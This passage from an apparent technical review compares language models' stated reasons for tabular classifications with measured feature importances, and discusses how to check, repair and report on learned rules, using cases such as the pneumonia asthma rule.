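The three tables have only 47 numeric columns in total, so a model that guessed could easily score anywhere from 20% to 47%. Only Gemma did clearly better than that. Asking for an explanation raised every model's average match but lowered the match in four of the twelve model-table pairs.

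The models predicted poorly, which limits what these figures can show. AUC ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, and on licence expiry Llama and Qwen did worse than guessing. A description of a poor classifier can still be accurate, but the prompt asked about a column's effect on the classification task, not on the model's own output. If long tenure makes expiry less likely, a model might state this correctly and still treat long tenure as a sign of expiry when predicting. AlMarri and colleagues would count this as a mismatch, even though the stated relation is true and the error is in the predictions.

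The measured direction can also be unreliable. The correlation ignores the size of a column's effect, so a column that changes the probability by a tenth of a percentage point can still count as clearly positive. The team also estimated each Shapley value from only four random orders of the columns, which adds noise.

The word "positive" may also have caused some mismatches. In the bankruptcy task, the positive class is bankruptcy, but a model might call high profits "positive" because they are good for the company. Agreement was highest for loan repayment, the only one of the three tasks where the positive class is the good outcome. With explanations, the four models together matched on 52% of columns in that task, against 38% in the other two. The gap could be due to chance, but it fits the team's suspicion that words such as "cash" and "profit" in column names influence the answers. A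 FeatLLM rule avoids this ambiguity because it names the class it supports.

### Language models beside a trained model

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted decision trees, using about 396,000 loans from the lending platform LendingClub. LightGBM, trained on 80% of the loans, reached an AUC of 0.73 on the rest. Three language models given no training examples reached between 0.61 and 0.67. The table shows how much some columns contributed to predictions, measured with Shapley values.

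| Column | LightGBM | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Length of loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

All three language models rely most on the loan's grade, while LightGBM relies most on its sub-grade. But a sub-grade such as B3 already includes the grade, B, so much of this difference comes from choosing between two columns with nearly the same information. Across the ten columns the paper lists, the rank correlation between LightGBM and Gemma is zero, where 1 would mean the same order. Adding the grade's contribution to the sub-grade's raises the correlation to 0.38.

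A higher interest rate raises the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM but lowers it in all three language models. Lenders charge riskier borrowers more, so a domain check would favour the language models. Yet LightGBM is more accurate. It probably uses the rate to correct for another column, such as sub-grade, as the age rule corrected for blood pressure in the earlier example. A stated direction can therefore be true of the world even when an accurate model uses the column in the opposite direction.

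The paper shows stated reasons for only two columns. All three language models generated explanations in which a high debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. Their Shapley values mostly matched this, but Gemma's became positive at high ratios. For sub-grade, every stated direction matched the Shapley values. Two columns are too few to estimate an agreement rate. The paper also doesn't independently support the three-task study, because the research teams overlap and both studies use LendingClub loans from the same public source.

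### An early comparison on census data

In an older experiment, the readable account was a regression fitted to the model's predictions, not something the model stated. In *TabLLM*, Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2023) had the language model T0 classify people in the Income dataset, also called the Adult census table, without any labelled examples. T0's AUC was 0.84. They fitted one logistic regression to T0's predictions and another to the true labels of the full training data. Each regression had 106 weights, one for each numeric column and each category. The table ranks the five features with the highest weights and the five with the lowest in T0's regression.

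| Feature | Rank for T0's predictions | Rank for the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | 1 | 2 |
| Master's degree | 2 | 6 |
| Doctorate | 3 | 4 |
| Bachelor's degree | 4 | 7 |
| Professional degree | 5 | 5 |
| Private household service | 102 | 105 |
| Left school in 12th grade | 103 | 79 |
| Preschool only | 104 | 106 |
| Farming or fishing | 105 | 98 |
| Unpaid work | 106 | 69 |

Hegselmann and colleagues describe this as strong agreement, which fits the top of the list, where T0's first five features are all among the other regression's first seven. The details differ more. A master's degree ranked above a doctorate for T0 but below it for the true labels. Unpaid work was the strongest sign of a low income for T0 but ranked only 69th for the true labels, perhaps because very few people in the table work without pay.

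Similar rankings do not prove similar reasoning, because a linear model can assign the same weights to very different classifiers. Suppose one classifier predicts a high income only for people with both a degree and a capital gain, and another predicts it for people with either. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear regression fitted to either classifier's predictions gives both features a weight of 0.5, yet the classifiers disagree on half the people. Any two reasonable predictors of income will also give weight to education and capital gains, however they combine them.

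A second experiment in the same paper shows that the features at the top of a list can match the data better than the rest. It used T0 to predict which patients over 70 in an insurer's records were near the end of life. The five features with the highest weights, such as atrial fibrillation, were all associated with a significantly higher risk in the records. Of the five with the lowest weights, only being female was associated with a significantly lower risk. Two of the others, a form of osteoarthritis and a borderline finding for glaucoma, were associated with a risk about 20% higher. A doctor who read only the top five features would have had no reason to question the weights. The low weights might still be useful as corrections, because these simple comparisons do not adjust for age.

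### Stronger models

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) used more capable models, GPT-5-mini and three others. Each model chose between two invented options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 new ones.

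The regression predicted 80% of the new choices. The attribute it identified as the main reason matched the one the model named in 61% of cases. Picking one of the four attributes at random would match 25% of the time, but always naming an attribute that favoured the choice would do better, even without any information about how the choice was made. Mismatches were more common when two attributes contributed almost equally to a choice (42%) than when one attribute was far ahead (11%).

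Freedman and Toni then took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute that the regression identified changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, while removing the stated one changed it in 36%. The regression, a small weighted sum much like the linear model in FeatLLM, therefore described the choices better than the language model's own statement did. When GPT-5-mini reasoned before answering, its stated and measured reasons matched more often, by 5 to 16 points depending on the topic. But for Ministral, a smaller open model, they matched less often in the reasoning version than in the ordinary one.

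Results on real tables are similar. Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 15 datasets, among them Adult, Car and German Credit. They compared each model's stated ranking of the columns with the accuracy it lost when they removed each column from the prompt. Some models were accurate but gave rankings that did not match the measured losses. A weakness of this measure is that removing a column the model uses badly makes the model more accurate, so that column would rank last in measured importance even if it influenced many predictions.

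Stated importance can also change with the wording of the request. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B whether two records described the same thing, such as the same camera, and how much each column mattered. For the same pair of records, the rankings from three prompt styles had an average correlation of about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5, and often between 0 and 0.5 for the other two models. Some of this variation may reflect real changes in which columns mattered, since each prompt also asked for a new decision, which the model may have reached differently. When the models scored individual words instead of whole columns, averaging the word scores often gave a column ranking almost unrelated to the direct one, which is harder to justify.

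The most favourable results come from a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and seven datasets, including heart disease, diabetes, income and bank marketing. An observer, which was another language model, saw a row and the first model's answer. It then predicted that model's answer for a second real row that differed in at most two columns, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

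gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

where a₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and a₁ its accuracy with it. An observer that improves from 76% to 84% has removed a third of its errors, so the gain is 0.33. Gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the 18 models. On average across models, the gain was 0.43 for diabetes but only 0.06 for moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them.

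Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. For example, the GPT-5 models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the observers' errors, while explanations from other companies' models removed 31.7%. The difference was consistent across all five model families, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. But roughly nine tenths of the benefit came from explanations by models that had no access to the reasoning behind the answer. A sensible explanation is useful mostly because different models share the same general knowledge. A list of rules can therefore predict many of a language model's decisions without describing how it makes them.

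Differences in the models and tests may explain why this result seems at odds with the financial study, where three of the four models did no better than guessing or barely better. The newer study used mostly far stronger models, and its smallest models also had more misleading explanations. The tests also differ in that an explanation can help an observer by mentioning one relevant column, even if the model would give the wrong direction for several others.

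There is also evidence that training can help models report their reasons. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using preset weights for each attribute, then asked the models to report those weights. They compared the reports with weights estimated from 5,000 choices and concluded that the models can describe these internal processes. The setup is useful because the researchers know which weights they trained into the model, whereas nobody knows how an ordinary language model would weigh the attributes of a heart patient.

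### How the measurement affects the result

A low match between stated and measured reasons can come from the way importance is measured. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared the words in a question that drove a model's answer with the words that drove its explanation. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the average rank correlation was 0.18 using LIME and 0.42 using a gradient method. The team then trained models to make their answers and explanations agree. The improvement carried over to new subjects but not from one attribution method to the other. A figure such as Gemma's 57% therefore depends on the method as well as the model.

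A classifier that takes text as input may split "age:50" into several pieces. Removing one piece could leave a different age or a fragment, and the prediction might then change for reasons unrelated to the patient's age. TabSHAP, whose deletion tests the previous section described, removes a column's whole name and value together. It also adds up the probabilities of different spellings of the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes", so that a shift between spellings is not counted as a change of answer.

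With this method, Chaudhary and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.65 between the feature importances of their fine-tuned language model and those of XGBoost on the Adult dataset. The language model gave relatively more importance to occupation and education, while XGBoost gave more to numerical features such as working hours. The team did not ask the language model for its reasons, so the experiment measured importance without comparing it with stated reasons. Repeating the experiment with stated rankings would be straightforward.

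### Whether people find faults by reading

An accurate explanation helps only if the reader notices what is wrong with the classifier. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models all made the same predictions, and the researchers varied only how many columns the model appeared to use and whether participants could see how it worked.

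People who saw a transparent model with few columns were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when it was right. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than people who could not see inside it, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a serious problem for the practice of reading top rules, because a short list of weighted rules is also a transparent model with few parts. However, the experiments concern mistakes on individual cases, and someone who inspects rules at leisure, with no case to decide, may do better.

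Attributions have a similar weakness. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes tests on models trained with a planted false signal, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. The researchers also ran a study in which they told one group of practitioners about possible false signals but not another. Explanations could reveal a model's reliance on a visible signal if the practitioner knew about the signal in advance. When the signal was unknown, none of the tested methods revealed it conclusively.

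*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to reveal an unknown false signal, and it proposes a score for how well they do so. The two positions are compatible if explanations contain traces of the signal that a calculation can detect but a person would overlook. In that case, readers would need to know what to look for, even with better explanations.

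The intensive care study by Gennatas and colleagues uncovered a coding fault that the clinicians hadn't been told about, which seems to contradict this. But the researchers found the fault by comparing the clinicians' ratings with death rates, not from the clinicians' reading of the rules. Han and colleagues had no such comparison for their table of top rules, eight of which have the wrong direction.

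## Dealing with rules that fail and reporting the check

A rule may fail the check because of a fault in the code, the data or the rater, so deleting it is rarely the best first step. The cholesterol rule for the Heart table pointed the wrong way because missing values were recorded as zero. Deleting the rule would leave those zeros in place, and they would distort the next cholesterol rule too. The repairs below are listed in the order to try them, because an early one can make a later one unnecessary.

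1. If the code does not compute the written rule, correct the code and keep the wording.
2. If a column contains or restates the answer, or staff fill it in after the outcome, remove the column from the table and the prompt, and have the language model write new rules. Deleting one rule is not enough, because other runs probably use the same column.
3. If a number stands for a missing value, find out what it means and recode it.
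4. If a run contains copies of a rule, merge them and add up their weights. This leaves every prediction unchanged.
5. If the direction still looks wrong, find out why before changing anything.

Step 3 requires care. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues analysed a table of 14,199 pneumonia patients in which 91% had a recorded heart rate of 0. The table had no heart rates between 40 and 120, so staff had apparently entered 0 for anyone in the normal range. A developer who treated the zeros as missing and filled in the average would give most patients a value calculated only from abnormal readings. It would be safer to put the zeros in a separate category, "normal or not measured".

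For step 5, a wrong direction has several possible causes:

| Possible cause | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Count the held-out labelled rows that satisfy the rule and calculate a margin of error | Get more labels, or drop the rule if that is impossible |
| The rule corrects for another column | Compare rows that are alike on that column | Keep the rule, with a note |
| The prompt's question does not match the label | Read how the table's makers defined the label | Correct the question and have new rules written |
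| The rater is wrong | Compare the rater's reason with the held-out rows | Keep the rule |
| People who satisfy the condition get different treatment | Ask practitioners and look at treatment records | Decide according to what the classifier is for |

### Refitting and testing after an edit

All of these repairs except merging copies change the rule features, so the old weights no longer fit. In the invented heart classifier, for example, deleting the blood pressure rule lowered accuracy by 9 points with the old weights but did not lower it after retraining. For FeatLLM, the developer has to make the edit and refit the weights in every run that contains the rule or a variant of it.

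Refitting can also undo the deletion of a rule, because a correlated rule can take over the deleted rule's weight. Overall accuracy will not show this, so the developer should also compare the weights before and after refitting and check the predictions for the rows that the deleted rule covered.

Developers should use one set of labelled rows to choose between edits and a second set, used only once, for the final test. Otherwise, the chosen edit will tend to look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries ten useless edits, and the measured change in accuracy for each has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will appear to gain about 3 points on average.

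### A rule that was true of the data and dangerous in use

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method learned if-then rules, one of which contained the pattern mentioned earlier, that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Caruana and colleagues write that hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, and the treatment there kept their death rate low. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If hospitals had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have missed the treatment that lowered their risk.

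The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression because, although they knew ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, they could not see what else the network had learned. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by simply changing the weight.

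Their caution was justified, because the readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted two decades later also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and they suspected the same cause. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s rule learner had no rules about chest pain or heart disease. So nobody could have found those problems by reading its rules, although the neural network had probably learned them.

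Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, estimated the size of these effects in pneumonia records from 1989. After adjustment for other recorded risk factors, the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease, and over 30% lower with a history of chest pain. Lowering the odds by 20% reduces a patient's risk from 10.9% to 8.9%. The estimates did not depend on the type of model, so switching to another type would not have removed the problem.

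They also found better survival among patients with creatinine above 5, a sign of severe kidney trouble, and suspect that these patients received more aggressive treatment. The upper limit of 5.0 in AgentScore's creatinine rule may have a similar explanation.

Deleting the asthma rule may not be enough, as this invented example of 1,000 pneumonia patients illustrates:

| Asthma | Uses an inhaler | Patients | Deaths |
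|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| Yes | No | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| No | Yes | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| No | No | 875 | 105 (12%) |

A logistic regression on the asthma and inhaler columns gives asthma a weight of 0.95 toward survival and the inhaler a weight of zero. If the developer deletes the asthma rule and refits, most of its effect remains, because the inhaler's weight rises to 0.63. Four in five patients with asthma then get a predicted risk of 6.7%, still far below the average of 11.3%.

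Setting the asthma weight to zero without refitting gives these patients a risk of 12%, the same as everyone else. This is probably still too low, because Caruana and colleagues write that people with asthma face a much higher risk if they are not hospitalised. An expert would have to choose a higher figure, since the records contain few asthma patients who were not hospitalised to estimate it from. In FeatLLM, where weights cannot be negative, the expert would have to add asthma as a rule for "dies" and keep its weight fixed during refitting, because training could otherwise push it back to zero.

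Caruana and colleagues mention another repair, relabeling all patients with asthma as deaths to reflect the care they needed. They object that this confuses care with death. Using "died or needed intensive care" as the outcome for every patient would be more transparent, though the classifier would then copy doctors' current habits about whom to admit.

### Whether to edit such a rule

The argument for editing the rule is that using the classifier would change the treatment the rule depends on. Once doctors send patients with asthma home because of a low score, the old death rate no longer applies to them. Held-out accuracy cannot detect this because the held-out patients also received the old treatment, so the edit will look like a mistake in that test.

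But there are good reasons to keep the rule if the aim is only to predict what happens under unchanged practice. A hospital might want to forecast its deaths for next winter, or compare its death rate with the rate expected for its mix of patients. Editing the classifier would make these predictions less accurate. In the example above, the classifier with its asthma weight set to zero would predict 12 deaths among the 100 patients with asthma, when only 5 die.

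Editing a rule also assumes the expert is right. In the intensive care study by Gennatas and colleagues, clinicians' mistakes accounted for half of the largest disagreements with the data. So an edit should rest on evidence that treatment differed, such as the share of patients with and without asthma who went to intensive care. A doctor's surprise at a rule is a reason to look for that evidence. If the evidence exists and the predictions will influence who gets treated, the rule should be edited, even if measured accuracy falls somewhat.

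A language model asked for sensible conditions would probably write a rule that uses asthma to predict death. FeatLLM's training could then reduce the rule's weight to zero but not make it negative, which offers some protection. Systems that let the language model rewrite its rules after seeing errors on labelled rows lack this protection.

### How two systems from 2026 revise rules

*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind for medical tables. The system gives a language model statistics on each column from the training rows, along with the model's own earlier notes on how each column should relate to the outcome. The model uses these to write a first set of rules as a Python function. In each later round, the system shows the model a sample of training patients that the current version of the function gets wrong and a separate sample that the previous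 version got right. The model then makes a small change to a threshold, weight or condition and records the reason.

The program keeps every version that passes automatic checks, even if accuracy has dropped. At the end, it picks the version with the best results on validation patients and tests it once on new patients. In one example, the first version correctly identified 95% of positive patients but only 15% of negative ones. Nine edits later, the two rates were better balanced, and the program chose that version. A reader can trace each change to a reason and a score, which helps when an edit turns out to be harmful.

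The measured benefit varied. The test sets were half positive, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Task | Training patients | Accuracy of the revised rules | A competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical care | 10 | 64.1% | 58.2% (an additive model) |
| Critical care | 1,000 | 70.8% | 76.9% (XGBoost) |
| Depression, from blood measurements | 10 | 53.3% | 55.5% (logistic regression) |
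| Depression, from blood measurements | 1,000 | 58.3% | 63.3% (XGBoost) |

Xu and colleagues emphasise F1, which combines the share of positive patients found with the share of positive predictions that are right. On these test sets, a program that labels every patient positive has an F1 of 0.667. The revised rules for the depression task scored lower than that at every sample size, between 0.59 and 0.62, so the fact that they ranked high on F1 with few patients is weak evidence that they are useful. The critical care result with ten patients is more convincing.

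Xu and colleagues do not report that clinicians reviewed the rules, and their automatic checks cover the code but not the medical reasons. They argue that clinically implausible thresholds are unlikely to stay hidden, because they usually cause errors on the training patients. The asthma case is a counterexample. In those hospitals' records, "asthma lowers the risk" would cause few errors and the medically correct rule would cause many, so feedback based on training errors would push the language model toward the dangerous version. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that readable rules do not guarantee causal validity or clinical safety.

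*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) gives people a more direct role in editing. Its experiments use text, not tables, but its editing process would also suit a tabular classifier. In the main one, a language model writes search patterns that find personal information, such as names, dates and case numbers, in court decisions. The program groups the errors, asks for corrections, and accepts a correction only if F1 on held-out text does not fall or precision (the share of matches that are right) improves. It later tries removing each rule in turn and drops those whose removal does no harm.

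The held-out test made a large difference. For types with a regular format, such as dates, F1 was 74.2 with the first set of rules, 63.2 after revision without the test, and 83.5 after revision with it. These figures are from single runs, but the differences are much larger than the variation of about 3 points between repeated runs.

A person can also attach a comment to a rule. Kovács and colleagues noticed that a rule for quantities was matching case numbers such as 1432/03, and wrote one sentence telling the model never to do this. They commented on two other rules as well. One round of repair took 92 seconds and changed F1 as follows:

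| Type of information | Comment on a rule? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Codes | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| Persons | Yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates and times | No | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic details | No | 40.4 | 37.7 |

Only the first change is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The drop for demographic details may be chance, but it is a reason to retest the whole classifier, not only the edited rule. The faulty quantity rule had passed its held-out test with perfect precision because it matched only two passages there. To avoid overrating such rules, the program ranks rules by a lower confidence limit on their precision. At the 95% level, two correct matches out of two give a limit of 0.34, compared with 0.89 for 95 out of 100.

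Kovács and colleagues inspected the rules themselves. They present the system as suitable for review by domain experts but did not test it with any.

### What a report of the check should contain

A report should let someone else repeat the check and disagree with it. The example below describes an invented check of a heart disease classifier.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and label | Decide who gets angiography; 1 means disease, 0 means no disease |
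| How the rules were chosen | Copies and opposites grouped across 20 runs, ranked by importance on 600 unlabelled patients |
| Importance covered | 40 groups, with 81% of total importance |
| Raters and criteria | Two cardiologists, working alone; direction compared with all patients, and a defensible threshold |
| Agreement | Both accepted 26, both rejected 4, disagreed on 10; kappa 0.29 |
| Controls | 10 rules with the class swapped; the raters caught 8 and 7 |
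| Failures | 1 code error, 2 rules affected by missing values, 3 in the wrong direction |
| Data tests | 300 held-out labelled patients; 31 groups right, 4 wrong, 5 too rare to judge |
| Edits | Cholesterol of 0 recoded as missing and all runs refitted; AUC on 300 further patients 0.84 before, 0.85 after |
| Not checked | The remaining rules; patients from other hospitals |

The purpose comes first because the asthma rule was right for one purpose and dangerous for another. The entry on edits should include edits the developer tried and dropped, since the best of many attempts tends to look better than it is. It should also state who saw which labelled rows, because test rows that an editor used to find a fault can no longer give a fair score for the repair. The full list of rules, with their code, weights and coverage, belongs in an appendix or a public file.

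### Two papers that limit their claims

Qiu and colleagues decline to treat one medically plausible tree as evidence of clinical validity, and they limit their other claims to what they measured. They compare trees by their number of nodes and by how well each rule separates the classes. These measures capture size and fit to the data, but not whether the rules make medical sense. They also warn that a tree can inherit the language model's biases, and they call for audits of finished trees.

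Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026) give similar warnings in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*. They asked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write rules from a table of 303 patients. The rules reached 70.5% and 80.3% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for a random forest (a large set of decision trees). They state that they did not formally evaluate clinical validity and that the results do not support clinical use. They also write that the rules "align with medical intuition", but describe no test of this plausibility claim.

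The printed rules contradict that claim. The paper defines 1 as heart disease and 0 as no disease, but one of GPT-4o's rules returns 0 for patients with angina during exercise and chest pain type 0, and another returns 0 for an ST depression above 2. Both are usually signs of disease. Since the rules were right for most test patients, the labels in the data file were probably reversed. If so, the random forest's "perfect recall" means it recognised every healthy patient, and its six errors were all patients with heart disease whom it classified as healthy.

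The published scores are also inconsistent. They fit a test set of 61 patients, but the recall figures require 33 positive patients for the two sets of rules and 29 for the other models. Alaswad and colleagues write that every method used the same test set, which cannot be true if the scores are correct. The comparison between the rules and the other models is therefore unreliable, although the warnings about clinical use still hold.
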